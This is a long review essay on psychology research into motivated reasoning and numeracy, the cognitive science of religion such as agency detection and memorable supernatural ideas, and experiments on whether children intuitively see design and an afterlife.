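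The definition of rationality can also be disputed. Gigerenzer's complaint that experimenters apply unsuitable standards is relevant here, because a person with good evidence for her opinion should be able to list more arguments for it than against it. Stanovich and West also count superstition and belief in astrology as failures of rationality, so a low rationality score partly reflects those beliefs and can't be used to explain them.

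The objections affect the distinction in general more than the result on my-side bias, which ability hardly reduced in any of these experiments.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The lawyer and psychologist Dan Kahan went further and argued that able people can be more biased than others. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. Some participants read that the results came from a trial of a skin-rash cream. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses the same numbers to explain the task.

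| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Most people notice that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, and conclude that the cream works. But the groups differ in size, and the contingency is negative:

ΔP = 223 ÷ 298 − 107 ÷ 128 ≈ 0.75 − 0.84 = −0.09

People who used the cream were less likely to get better. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream appeared to help. Two more groups saw the numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime rose and cities where it fell.

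Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream, but people were more often right about the gun ban when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people who answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who answered seven.

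Kahan and colleagues think numerate people use their skill selectively. Suppose the table shows that the ban was associated with more crime, but a quick glance wrongly suggests less. A conservative who opposes the ban dislikes that first impression, so she looks again and, if she is good with numbers, finds the correct answer. When a quick glance suggests more crime, she is satisfied and doesn't check. A liberal does the reverse.

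Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, meaning reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group. One voter's mistake about gun laws has practically no effect on policy, but she can lose the trust of friends and colleagues by disagreeing with them. So the mistake can serve her interests even though a society of people who reason this way makes worse decisions. Glüer and Spectre (2024) dispute the label in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, arguing that in Kahan's account the motive affects whether people reason, and that the reasoning itself is not biased.

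### Replications

Kahan's finding about numeracy has mostly failed to replicate. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that politics affected people's answers but did not find that it affected numerate people more. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data first, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether this was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that failures to replicate might come from small samples that did not represent the American public.

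Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. To answer the objection about samples, they used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each participant saw a table on one of five subjects, such as gun control, health care or illegal immigration, with the numbers from the original study.

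Participants were about nine percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy made them 11 points more likely to be right whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, less numerate people were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, while more numerate people were only two points more likely. That is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though chance could explain the difference between the groups.

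Much of the bias may arise because the table is hard to interpret. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave participants a problem on a European controversy, whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affects support for extremism, and then gave them the same problem again with help. Explaining the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People who cannot easily work out what evidence shows seem to fall back on what they already believe. That would explain why *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* (2020) reports bias at every level of numeracy, since even a numerate participant may not bother to do the division.

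### What able people already know

In American opinion surveys, educated political opponents often disagree more than uneducated ones, on subjects from climate change to fracking. If intelligence does not make people more partisan, this pattern needs another explanation. Intelligent people may have read more about the subject, mostly from sources they trust, and rely on that reading when they judge something new. A conservative who has studied arguments against gun bans for years has both a political identity and a set of factual beliefs. Kahan's experiment could not separate the effects of the two, because a result that conflicted with her politics also contradicted her beliefs.

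Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, statistically separated the effects of political identity and prior factual beliefs in three studies. Political identity affected people's reasoning, but no more among cognitively sophisticated people than among others. Prior factual beliefs had more influence on sophisticated people in most analyses. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for this second pattern in their larger sample and did not find it, so the explanation based on prior beliefs is not secure either.

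A different experiment, in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), measured how people changed their minds. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated the probability that 16 political statements were true. After each rating they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew to be correct two times in three. Later they rated the statements again. If someone starts at 80% and sees "false", Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

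(0.8 × ⅓) ÷ (0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔) ≈ 0.67

Someone who thinks a statement is 20% likely to be true and then sees "false" should drop to about 11%. Tappin and colleagues compared participants' second ratings with those given by Bayes' rule. People with higher CRT scores came closer to the Bayesian ratings and showed little sign of leaning further towards their own party. A one-word hint is much simpler than a newspaper article or a sermon and leaves less to argue with, so this is a better test of how people weigh evidence than of how they interpret it.

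### Two Nobel laureates

Shermer adds that experts in one field may know little about another. He mentions Barry Fell, a Harvard marine biologist whose bestseller claimed that Egyptians, Phoenicians and others reached America before Columbus. Fell seems not to have known that archaeologists had already considered those ideas and rejected them for lack of evidence.

Two Nobel laureates have defended ideas used to support homeopathy. Brian Josephson shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on superconductors. In a 1997 letter to *New Scientist*, he defended research on the memory of water. He argued that the objection that no molecules of the original substance remain misses the point, because homeopaths attribute the effect to changes in the water's structure. Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering HIV. In 2009 he reported that highly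 diluted solutions of bacterial DNA gave off electromagnetic signals, and in 2010 he told *Science* that homeopathy was not right about everything but that high dilutions were right.

Both men used their scientific knowledge to defend the idea, as Shermer's thesis predicts, but neither case shows that the man first accepted it for some other reason. Josephson's point about structure is a coherent reply to one objection, but it does not explain why trials with coded samples fail.

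We hear about cases like these because they are surprising, so they cannot show whether intelligence protects people from bias. To find out, we would need to count the laureates who accept homeopathy and those who do not, and do the same for other people, as we would when testing a remedy. More than 600 people have won a Nobel Prize in the sciences. Two believers among them would be a much smaller share than that of homeopathy users among the public, but nobody has surveyed the other laureates. The cases do show that exceptional ability does not guarantee protection, though few people would have claimed that it does.

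### From politics to religion and remedies

Most of these experiments used political questions or puzzles. Stanovich and West's finding about religion and honesty comes closest to religious belief, but it concerns what religion does to people, not whether God exists. A bias that is equally strong at every level of ability also does not explain why intelligent people are, on average, slightly less religious.

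The studies of paranormal belief that Shermer reviews have conflicting results. Georgia high school students with higher IQs were less superstitious in 1974, but Richard Walker, Steven Hoekstra and Rodney Vogl found no relation between scientific knowledge and paranormal belief among students at three colleges. The psychologist Stuart Vyse suggests that New Age ideas appeal to educated people who would reject older superstitions. An intelligent person's beliefs may therefore depend partly on which ideas are respectable among the people she knows.

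Kahan's theory would also apply differently to religion and to homeopathy. He thinks identity-protective reasoning is rare because few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure infections, for example. Religious belief often is a sign of loyalty, and someone who abandons it may lose friends, a marriage or a place in a community, so able believers could have a strong motive to defend it. Researchers have since tested that prediction on religious belief. Most users of homeopathy risk no such loss if they change their minds. They also suffer from their own mistakes in a way voters do not, since a person who relies on a useless remedy for a serious illness stays ill.

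## From 1993: religion as a by-product of ordinary thinking

Group loyalty might explain why an intelligent believer defends her faith, but not how people came to think of gods. Around 1980, a few anthropologists, philosophers and scholars of religion began to look for an answer in cognitive psychology. In *Recent Trends in the Cognitive Science of Religion*, the philosopher Robert McCauley describes their basic assumption that religious thinking does not differ in kind from everyday thinking.

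According to the by-product account, people need no special faculty for religion, just as they need none for reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved an ability specifically for reading, so readers rely on eyesight and language. Atran and Norenzayan (2004), in *Religion's Evolutionary Landscape*, argue that religion similarly uses abilities that evolved for handling objects, recognising animals and understanding other people. Other researchers think that natural selection favoured religion itself, perhaps because it helped large groups cooperate. The by-product account is meant to explain why the idea of a god occurs to people at all; on this account, which god they believe in depends largely on upbringing.

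### False alarms and missed predators

The best-known mechanism is agency detection, the tendency to see a purposeful being behind an event or trace. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people interpret unclear things as human because other humans matter so much to them. They see a face in a cloud, or take thunder for the anger of a god. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea to animals and other agents, proposing that humans have a "hyperactive agent detection device" (HADD).

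The evolutionary argument for such a device compares two mistakes. Suppose a man hears a rustle in the grass. Running away for nothing costs him one unit of effort, and staying when there is a leopard costs him 1,000. If *p* is the chance of a leopard, he should run when:

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1

This holds whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,001. So he should run even if only two rustles in 1,000 come from leopards, although 998 of every 1,000 escapes will then be needless. *Religion and Morality* sets out the general principle that natural selection should favour minds that avoid the more harmful mistake. Barrett suggested that, as a result, people sense beings who are not there, which makes it easier to believe in spirits and gods.

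The calculation shows when running is the better choice, but not what the man should believe. He can run while thinking the noise is probably the wind, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2018), in *Seeking the supernatural*, point out another gap. Someone startled by a shadow in a forest already believes in people and animals, so it is unclear why he would conclude that he had met a god.

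### Minds behind events

Barrett and Jonathan Lanman tried to close this gap in 2008 with a second step. After sensing a being, a person uses theory of mind, or mentalizing, the ability to work out what others think and want. For example, a woman sees a curtain move unexpectedly and feels that somebody is there. She then remembers that it is the anniversary of her grandfather's death and concludes that he wanted to visit her.

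People can also attribute an event to a mind without sensing anyone's presence. In *The naturalness of weird beliefs* (2010), the psychologist Stuart Wilson recalls a week in which his washing machine broke, he ripped his carpet, he caught a cold and his kitchen work surface came off the wall. When his toilet then failed to flush, he raised his arms to the sky and screamed "Why me?", although he is a sceptic. The psychologist Jesse Bering thinks people react this way because they apply their understanding of other people's intentions to events that nobody intended.

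Brain imaging suggests that believers think of God as someone with a mind. Van Leeuwen and van Elk describe a 2009 study by Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues, who scanned religious people while they prayed in their own words, recited a set prayer and a nursery rhyme, and made wishes to Santa Claus. Brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were more active during the prayer in their own words than during the other tasks. Because the participants already believed in God, the study doesn't show why people come to believe.

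### Ideas that are slightly strange

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer wanted to explain why some religious ideas spread and others do not. According to Wilson's summary of his theory, people sort things into persons, animals, plants, artefacts and inanimate objects, and have expectations about the physical, biological and mental properties of each. Boyer argued that an idea is easiest to remember and pass on if it breaks just one or two of these expectations.

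A statue that hears prayers is an example. It stays where the sculptor put it and would break if it fell, but it can listen. If it could also hear every prayer in the world at once, the idea would be harder to remember, which in Boyer's view is why people pray to statues from close by. A strange idea must also have interesting consequences. People can ask a listening statue for help, but nothing interesting follows from a tree that disappears in moonlight, even though it also breaks an expectation.

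Early memory experiments supported Boyer. In the first of four that Barrett and Melanie Nyhof reported in 2001, 48 American students recalled the expectation-breaking parts of unfamiliar folk tales better than the ordinary parts. In the second, 52 students passed a story from one to the next, and expectation-breaking ideas survived better than merely bizarre ones. The advantage remained after three months. In the same year, Boyer and Charles Ramble found similar effects in France, Gabon and Nepal.

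In 2013, Konika Banerjee and colleagues tested the limit of one or two broken expectations with children aged seven to nine. The children remembered story ideas that broke one or two expectations better than ordinary ideas, but not ideas that broke three.

Other results depended on how the researchers presented the ideas. In 2006 Lauren Gonce, Afzal Upal and colleagues found that people who read a bare list remembered the ordinary ideas better than the strange ones, which had an advantage only when they were part of a story. Also in 2006, Ara Norenzayan, Scott Atran and others found that after a week, people remembered a collection of mostly ordinary ideas with a few strange ones better than a collection that was entirely ordinary or very strange. The mostly ordinary mixture may be closer to real religious texts, in which most of what happens is unremarkable.

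A harder problem for Boyer is that the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam breaks many expectations at once. He has no body, is everywhere and knows everything. One reply is that believers use a simpler idea in practice. In 1996 Barrett and Frank Keil had people read stories. In one, God is answering a prayer elsewhere when a drowning boy calls for help. Many readers later remembered that God had finished with the first prayer before turning to the boy, although they had said God can do any number of things at once. But the story says God responded "before long", which invites that reading.

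Remembering an idea is also different from believing it. Mickey Mouse is a talking animal and very easy to remember, but nobody worships him. Atran and Norenzayan criticise purely cognitive theories for failing to distinguish him from Moses. In *The Mickey Mouse problem*, researchers asked people to invent either a religious or a fictional being with five supernatural abilities. The religious beings had more unusual mental powers and fewer unusual physical ones, and people judged them more likely to be beneficial. So a god may need to know things that matter to people and be able to help them. In most of these memory experiments, the researchers supplied the strange ideas, so the results concern how ideas spread once somebody has thought of them.

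### Do believers see more agents?

If an oversensitive detector leads to belief in gods, people who see agents too readily should be more religious. People easily see faces that are not there. Van Leeuwen and van Elk cite experiments in which people reported a face in as many as 30 to 40% of pictures of pure visual noise. Nearly everyone shown Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 film of moving triangles and a circle described the shapes as quarrelling or chasing one another, but this was reasonable because Heider and Simmel had made the shapes move like people.

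Some studies did find a link with belief. In 2013 Michiel van Elk had people look for a walking figure among moving dots, and believers in the paranormal reported more figures that were not there than sceptics did. But the belief may have come first, since someone who expects ghosts may be more likely to report a figure. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* describes a test at a paranormal fair, where visitors sorted ambiguous pictures into faces and houses. The bias was among the sceptics, who mistook faces for houses more often than believers did. The believers' answers were no better than guesses.

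Van Leeuwen and van Elk report that experiments have failed to increase religious belief by prompting people to detect agents, or to increase agent detection by prompting religious thoughts. In a study by Bastiaan Rutjens, people who saw a pair of eyes while answering questions about religion were slightly less religious than people who saw a geometric figure. Jonathan Jong found no effect in four studies. Van Elk and colleagues tested the reverse in six studies and found that showing people words such as "God", "angel" and "devil" did not make them detect more agents. Brief cues of this kind have often proved unreliable in psychology, so these failures are weaker evidence against a causal link than they would be if the method were sound.

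### Does fear make people see agents?

The leopard argument implies that people make more false detections when they feel threatened. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 people. They frightened some participants with threatening pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. Participants then looked for walking figures among dots, listened for voices in noise, or judged whether shapes were moving on purpose. The frightened participants made no more false detections than the others. When the task was to find a person, participants generally tended to answer that nobody was there. Their answers were unrelated to their supernatural beliefs.

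Other researchers had reported that fear does increase such errors. In most of these experiments, including those of Maij and colleagues, the frightening thing had nothing to do with the being participants were looking for. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, avoided this weakness. They sent 199 people into an empty, foggy virtual forest and asked them to press a button whenever they noticed a being. Everyone expected the same number of beings, but some had heard that the beings were hostile and others that they were neutral. Those who expected hostile beings did not make significantly more false detections.

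People in a laboratory know that no leopard can hurt them, so these experiments cannot rule out a stronger reaction to real danger. But the experiments do contradict the claim that any unclear sight or sound sets off a false alarm.

Gervais, Najle and Caluori (2021), in *The Origins of Religious Disbelief*, call the hyperactive agency detector "oft posited, never substantiated". They add in a note that many or most graduate students in the field have tried to find evidence for it in studies and failed. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that some failures went unpublished. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, likewise find no supporting evidence in almost 30 years, and complain that researchers still cite the detector to explain belief.

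The theory still has defenders. Willard and Russell-Wilks discuss a 2024 review by Atkinson, who thinks critics have confused the claim that the detector gave rise to religion with the claim that it sustains existing belief. They answer that a detector with no demonstrated bias can do neither. A more promising defence is that the experiments tested a narrow version of the theory. *Religion and Morality* describes a broader one, in which people attribute patterns and unexplained events to an unseen agent. Asking people to look for figures among dots does not test whether they see a purpose behind an illness or a drought.

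### Expectation instead of an oversensitive detector

Marc Andersen has proposed that people see beings who are not there because they expect them and cannot see clearly. He thinks the brain combines expectation with evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone has to say whether a display of moving dots contains a walking person. If *k* is how many times likelier the display is with a walker than without one, then:

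P(walker | display) = prior × *k* ÷ (prior × *k* + 1 − prior)

The prior is the chance that the person gave to a walker before looking. The table compares two people with different priors.

| Display | Prior of 75% | Prior of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (*k* = 100) | 99.7% | 97% |
| Blurred (*k* = 2) | 86% | 40% |
| Nothing but noise (*k* = 1) | 75% | 25% |

The prior hardly matters when the display is clear but decides the answer when the display is pure noise. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested this with 74 people. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other that 25% did, when the true figure was 50%. The first group was more inclined to report a walker. The gap between the groups grew from a *d* of 0.79 with the least noise to 1.55 with the most, though only the gap at the highest noise level was clearly beyond chance.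 Noise made people miss more walkers, the opposite of what an oversensitive detector would do, and supernatural belief did not predict their answers.

People who could see almost nothing may have answered according to the percentage they had heard. The researchers acknowledge this, and report that expectation had no effect on the 26 participants who guessed the purpose of the study early. However, Andersen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an empty virtual forest, where people who expected more beings reported more of them.

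This could explain some religious experiences. A pilgrim who visits a shrine at dusk after hearing that the Virgin Mary appears there has a strong expectation and a poor view. Van Leeuwen and van Elk think that believers seek out such places. In their model, a person learns from others that God exists, then looks for experiences that support a more personal belief, such as "God visited me in the hospital". The model fits the evidence better than Barrett's does, but it cannot explain how the first people to believe in a god got the idea.

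Some feelings of presence may have a different cause. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* attributes them to errors in how the brain tracks a person's own body. In 2014 Olaf Blanke and colleagues had blindfolded volunteers move a lever in front of them while a robot touched their backs with the same movements. When the touch came half a second late, some volunteers felt that somebody was standing behind them.

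### Mind-reading ability and belief

If people use mentalizing to think about gods, those who find mentalizing difficult might be less likely to believe. In 2012 Norenzayan, Will Gervais and Kali Trzesniewski found that North Americans with more autistic traits tended to be less religious. McCauley counts at least a dozen later studies, with mixed results. Van Leeuwen and van Elk report that, in a large American and Dutch sample, autistic traits explained almost none of the variation in belief. In 2016 Paul Reddish and colleagues found no difference in belief between autistic people and others.

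In 2013, Aiyana Willard and Norenzayan examined several tendencies together in two samples of 492 and 920 people. People with more mentalizing ability believed in God somewhat more, but mainly because they were also more inclined to see mind and body as separate, for example by thinking that a mind could survive its body. Teleological explanation, or explaining a thing by what it is for, accounted for a smaller part of the link. The tendency to see human qualities in objects and in nature went with paranormal belief, but not with belief in God. That counts against Guthrie's theory, though Willard and Russell-Wilks cite a 2020 study by Willard and others that did link this tendency to belief in supernatural beings. Data from a single survey also cannot establish which tendency came first. Belief in God may lead people to separate mind from body, since churches teach that the soul survives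 the body.

In a survey of 1,417 American adults by Gervais and colleagues, mentalizing was very weakly linked to religious belief. A mentalizing score one standard deviation lower went with about 0.05 standard deviations more disbelief, and the range of plausible values included zero. A religious upbringing predicted belief much better. The survey measured mentalizing by asking people how well they take others' perspectives, which some people may not know.

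Willard and Russell-Wilks doubt that researchers should have expected a strong link between understanding minds and believing in God. Thinking about what God wants requires some understanding of minds, but a better understanding need not make anyone more likely to believe, just as understanding fictional characters well does not lead a reader to think they exist.

### Gods as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people invent gods by trying to explain things that matter to them, not by mistaking a rustle for a being. Villagers who depend on the weather and cannot explain a violent storm may conclude that an angry being caused it. That explanation also suggests a response, since the being might accept an apology or a gift. On this account, belief takes effort, and later generations develop it further.

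One of their examples comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. When a granary collapsed on some people, he pointed out that termites had eaten the supports. The Azande already knew that, but they blamed witchcraft because termites did not explain why the granary fell at that moment on those people.

The proposal might also explain why religious explanations of weather and disease have become rarer where scientific ones are available. Willard and Russell-Wilks report that rainmaking rituals in China declined because people came to understand rain differently, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed. It is hard to notice that a ritual has failed, because rain eventually comes and a village that repeats its ritual until then will seem to have succeeded.

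Most of the evidence for the proposal is indirect and comes from studies of when people attribute thoughts and feelings to animals, machines and the weather. The proposal is consistent with the finding that people who see more figures in noise are not reliably more religious. But Willard and Russell-Wilks knew of that finding when they made the proposal, so it cannot serve as a test of the proposal.

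## From 1999: whether children are born believers

If ordinary mental abilities lead people to think of gods, the idea should come easily to children, who have many of those abilities by age five. Some psychologists go further and say that humans are innately religious. They have tested this by asking children why things exist, what happens after death and what God knows.

### Three meanings of "innately religious"

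The phrase "born believers" can mean that babies already believe in a god at birth, that they have tendencies that make such a belief easy to learn, or that a child who grows up in ordinary surroundings will probably come to believe.

People seem to learn some things easily because they have a tendency towards them. They readily learn to fear snakes, for example, though someone who has never come across a snake probably won't fear them. But a child can also be likely to learn something without any special tendency towards it. Nearly every child in Finland learns to read, but only because schools teach it. So if most children in ordinary surroundings come to believe in God, this may be because they find the idea natural, or because ordinary surroundings usually include adults who believe.

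Justin Barrett, who proposed the oversensitive agent detector, argues in *Born Believers* (2012) that natural tendencies typically lead children in ordinary surroundings to believe. In an essay for Big Questions Online, he compares a born believer to a born musician, who does not play at birth but has a strong natural bent for music. He sees no strong evidence that babies either believe or disbelieve in God. By "God" he means a being with a mind who helped design or order the world, knows more than any human and lives for ever.

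One reader objected that Barrett had defined the question so that only his answer was possible. Barrett replied that he had chosen the features of God supported by research on children and left out others, such as God being three persons in one. Stewart Guthrie, who wrote *Faces in the Clouds*, supported Barrett's general position but pointed out that many gods know little, had little to do with making the world, and can die. This is a problem for Barrett's definition, because if children everywhere were drawn to an all-knowing, immortal creator, we would expect most societies to worship one. Barrett agreed that people are drawn to believe in ghosts, spirits and local gods as well as in a cosmic God. That claim is easier to defend, but it is about supernatural beings in general, not the God of the monotheistic religions.

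### Why rocks are pointy

Much of Barrett's case rests on research into how readily children explain things by their purpose. In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, the psychologist Kelemen (1999) asked American four- and five-year-olds and adults what various things were for, and told them they could answer "nothing". Adults gave purposes for artifacts such as clocks and for body parts such as ears. Children gave purposes for almost everything, saying, for example, that clouds are for raining and that lions are "to go in the zoo".

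Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, then tested 48 schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates with a different method, in case the younger children had misunderstood the word "for". The participants looked at pictures of prehistoric animals and natural objects and chose between a physical explanation of each feature and one that gave it a purpose. The physical explanation of a pointy rock was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. For the purpose, half the participants heard that the rock was pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on it and smash it, and half heard that it was so that itchy animals could scratch themselves on it. The table shows how often each group chose the purpose for the four natural objects (a rock, a pond, a sand dune and a green stone).

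| Group | Average age | Purpose that served the object itself | Purpose that served animals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | 7 | 78% | 63% | 71% |
| Second grade | 8 | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Fourth grade | 10 | 44% | 69% | 57% |
| Undergraduates | adult | 13% | 9% | 11% |

Someone who guessed would choose the purpose half the time. The two younger groups chose it more often than that, the oldest children close to half the time, and the undergraduates much less often.

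Kelemen also counted the children who chose a purpose for at least two of the four objects: 13 of 16 in first grade, 15 of 16 in second and 12 of 16 in fourth. But we would expect about 11 of 16 to do so by guessing, because 11 of the 16 possible ways to answer four two-option questions include at least two purposes. The averages for the two younger grades are better evidence.

A second experiment, with 48 other children, tested whether those in the first had treated the task as a game. The experimenter first explained how scientists think clouds form, from water that rises as vapour, cools and collects in drops. The results were much the same, except that the fourth graders' preference for explanations that cite a purpose shifted.

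### From purposes to a designer

Kelemen (2004), in *Are Children "Intuitive Theists"?*, proposed a link between believing that a rock is pointy for a reason and believing in a god. Babies understand very early that people act towards goals, and young children soon learn that people make objects for particular uses. When children do not know what physically caused a mountain, they may treat it as if someone had made it too. Kelemen suggested that by about the age of five, children may have a working hypothesis that some non-human being designed nature. She did not claim that they worship this being or have religious feelings about it. She also did not think that children simply copy their parents, because a study found that parents mostly answer children's questions about nature with causes, not purposes.

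She drew on the work of the psychologist Margaret Evans, who asked children in the American Midwest questions such as how the very first sun bear got here. Evans compared children from Christian fundamentalist homes with other children. Among those aged eight to ten, roughly 70% in each group said in their own words that someone had created the animal. When they rated suggested answers, such as "God made it" and "it changed from a different kind of animal", agreement with creation was between 94% and 98%.

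The younger children from non-fundamentalist homes, aged five to seven, strongly endorsed creation when Evans offered it as an answer. When they answered in their own words, they were as likely to say that the first animals had simply appeared as to say that God had made them. So they readily accepted God as an answer but did not reliably think of it themselves, and because they lived in the United States, they had very probably heard it before.

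Kelemen and DiYanni (2005), in *Intuitions About Origins*, tested whether the same children who see purposes in nature also see a designer. They asked 55 London pupils, aged six to seven or nine to ten, why the first ever thunderstorm, bird or river existed, and later whether someone or something had made it or it had just happened. Children who explained things by their purpose also tended to say that someone or something had made them. Kelemen and DiYanni had chosen England partly because its people are less religious than Americans. But according to school records, 40% of these children came from Christian families, 31% from Muslim ones and 5% from Hindu ones, and only 11% were explicitly listed as having no religion. The researchers did not know how many of the families practised their religion, but most of the children had probably heard of a creator.

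### Scientists in a hurry

If education only covers up a preference for explanations based on purpose, that preference should reappear in educated adults who have no time to think. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, by Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), describes a test in which physical scientists from leading American universities judged whether sentences such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" were true or false. This example is false because trees release oxygen as a by-product of making sugar.

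Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these false purposes than scientists who could take their time, although they still judged most of the control sentences correctly. Overall, scientists accepted fewer than undergraduates did, but about as many as humanities scholars. So a long education seems to reduce the tendency, but a career in science doesn't seem to reduce it further.

It is unclear what a hurried answer shows. A reader with only a few seconds may take the sentence about trees to mean that animals depend on the oxygen trees produce, which is true. The control sentences included a few false purposes, such as that people chew food to strengthen their jaws, but most people know why they chew, so these controls do not entirely remove the problem. *Cultural influences on the teleological stance* (Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) mentions one unpublished attempt to repeat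 the effect of time pressure that failed, although the effect has appeared in several other American samples and an Irish one.

### Tests in China

In the Book of Genesis, God makes the sun and moon to light the earth, and plants for food. Western children could have learned from such teaching to look for purposes in nature. Several of the same researchers therefore repeated their experiments in China, where the state is officially atheist and most people say they have no religion.

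Schachner, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?*, gave the test about rocks and animals to 48 schoolchildren in Baoding and 16 students in Beijing. First graders chose purposes as often for natural objects as for animals, and older participants increasingly rejected them for natural objects. Schachner and colleagues see this as evidence that the tendency may be universal. But no age group chose purposes much more than half the time, and guessing would produce a rate of about half. The researchers answer that the children differed from one another more than they would have if all had been guessing, so some must have preferred purposes and others physical causes. The result is still weaker than the American one, in which the average seven- or eight-year-old chose a purpose nearly three times in four.

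Rottman and colleagues gave 105 Chinese university students the test that the American scientists had taken. Students who had at most 5.3 seconds for each sentence accepted 14 percentage points more of the false purpose-based explanations than students with unlimited time. Time pressure raised errors on the control sentences by only six points. The Chinese students accepted fewer false explanations than American undergraduates had (*d* = 0.67), and those who knew more biology or geology tended to accept fewer, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.30. Belief in gods made no detectable difference, though few of the students believed in them.

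In *Reasoning about nature's agency and design in the cultural context of China*, Järnefelt, Zhu and colleagues (2018) showed 254 students photographs of things such as giraffes, mountains and hurricanes. They asked 141 of the students whether any being had purposely made these things, and on average those students said yes to 75% of the pictures. They asked the other 113 whether a human had made the same things, and those students said yes to 16%. Students with unlimited time to answer said yes to a being more often than not, and students with less than a second said yes 13 percentage points more often than that.

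The experiment has two weaknesses. Järnefelt and colleagues excluded 147 people, more than a third of everyone tested, because they answered too few questions or made too many mistakes on the control pictures. Most of them were in the hurried groups. Also, the Mandarin phrase used for "just happened" literally means "appeared on their own", which could suggest that a mountain made itself.

Half of the 254 students called themselves atheists, but none of them rejected every belief and practice in a survey of 42 questions about things such as ancestral spirits, lucky days and feng shui. Their average agreement that nature is a powerful being was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. So people can see nature as purposely made without believing in the God of Genesis. But these students had grown up with supernatural ideas, and the experiment does not show how they would have answered if they had not.

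### Purpose or relationship

In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin (2013) object to this whole line of research. They argue that someone who gives a purpose for a natural thing may be describing how living things depend on one another. A person who says that pine trees are homes for birds may mean only that birds nest in them. Birds do nest in pine trees, and they help the trees by eating harmful insects and spreading seeds. A person can say this without believing that someone designed the tree.

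ojalehto and colleagues think that Kelemen's account leaves two things unexplained. Babies already distinguish animals from artifacts, so it would be odd for schoolchildren to confuse them. And many Indigenous people, who often give purposes for natural things, know more about the plants and animals around them than most Western-educated adults do. Menominee people in Wisconsin, for example, say that porcupines may kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting light reach the ground. On this account, Western children give fewer purposes as they grow older because school teaches them to think about each thing separately.

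Rottman and colleagues reply that Chinese adults tend to group things by relationship, pairing a monkey with a banana, while Americans tend to pair it with a panda. If thinking about relationships led people to give answers that appeal to purpose, Chinese adults should give more of them than Americans, but they give fewer. This is evidence against ojalehto's explanation, though it isn't decisive, because Chinese and American students also differ in what their schools and families teach them about religion.

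The objection is strongest against sentences like the one about trees and oxygen, where people can easily mistake a true relationship for a purpose. It is weaker against the question Järnefelt and colleagues asked, because someone who says that a being purposely made a mountain can hardly mean that goats live on it. For children, the nearest equivalent is the link Kelemen and DiYanni found between seeing purposes in nature and believing in a maker, in a study of 55 pupils, most of whom had a religious background.

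### The mouse and the alligator

Most religions teach that there is an afterlife, and some psychologists think that children assume there is one without being taught. In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children aged three to twelve a puppet play in which an alligator ate a mouse, then asked whether the dead mouse still had various abilities. Children of all ages were more likely to say that his thoughts and feelings continued than that his body still worked, and the difference was larger among the younger ones. If children learned about the afterlife only from religious teaching, we would expect the youngest to believe in it least. Bering concluded that people may be predisposed to think of the mind as separate from the body.

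Bering, Bjorklund and Carlos Hernández Blasi repeated the play in Spain in 2005, with children of about five to twelve at a Catholic school or a secular one. The Catholic pupils were more likely to say that the mouse's abilities continued after it died. In both schools, older children said so less often than younger ones, and children thought that feelings and wishes outlasted bodily functions. Catholic schooling therefore seems to have raised the level of belief without changing its pattern. However, the secular pupils may still have learned about heaven from their families.

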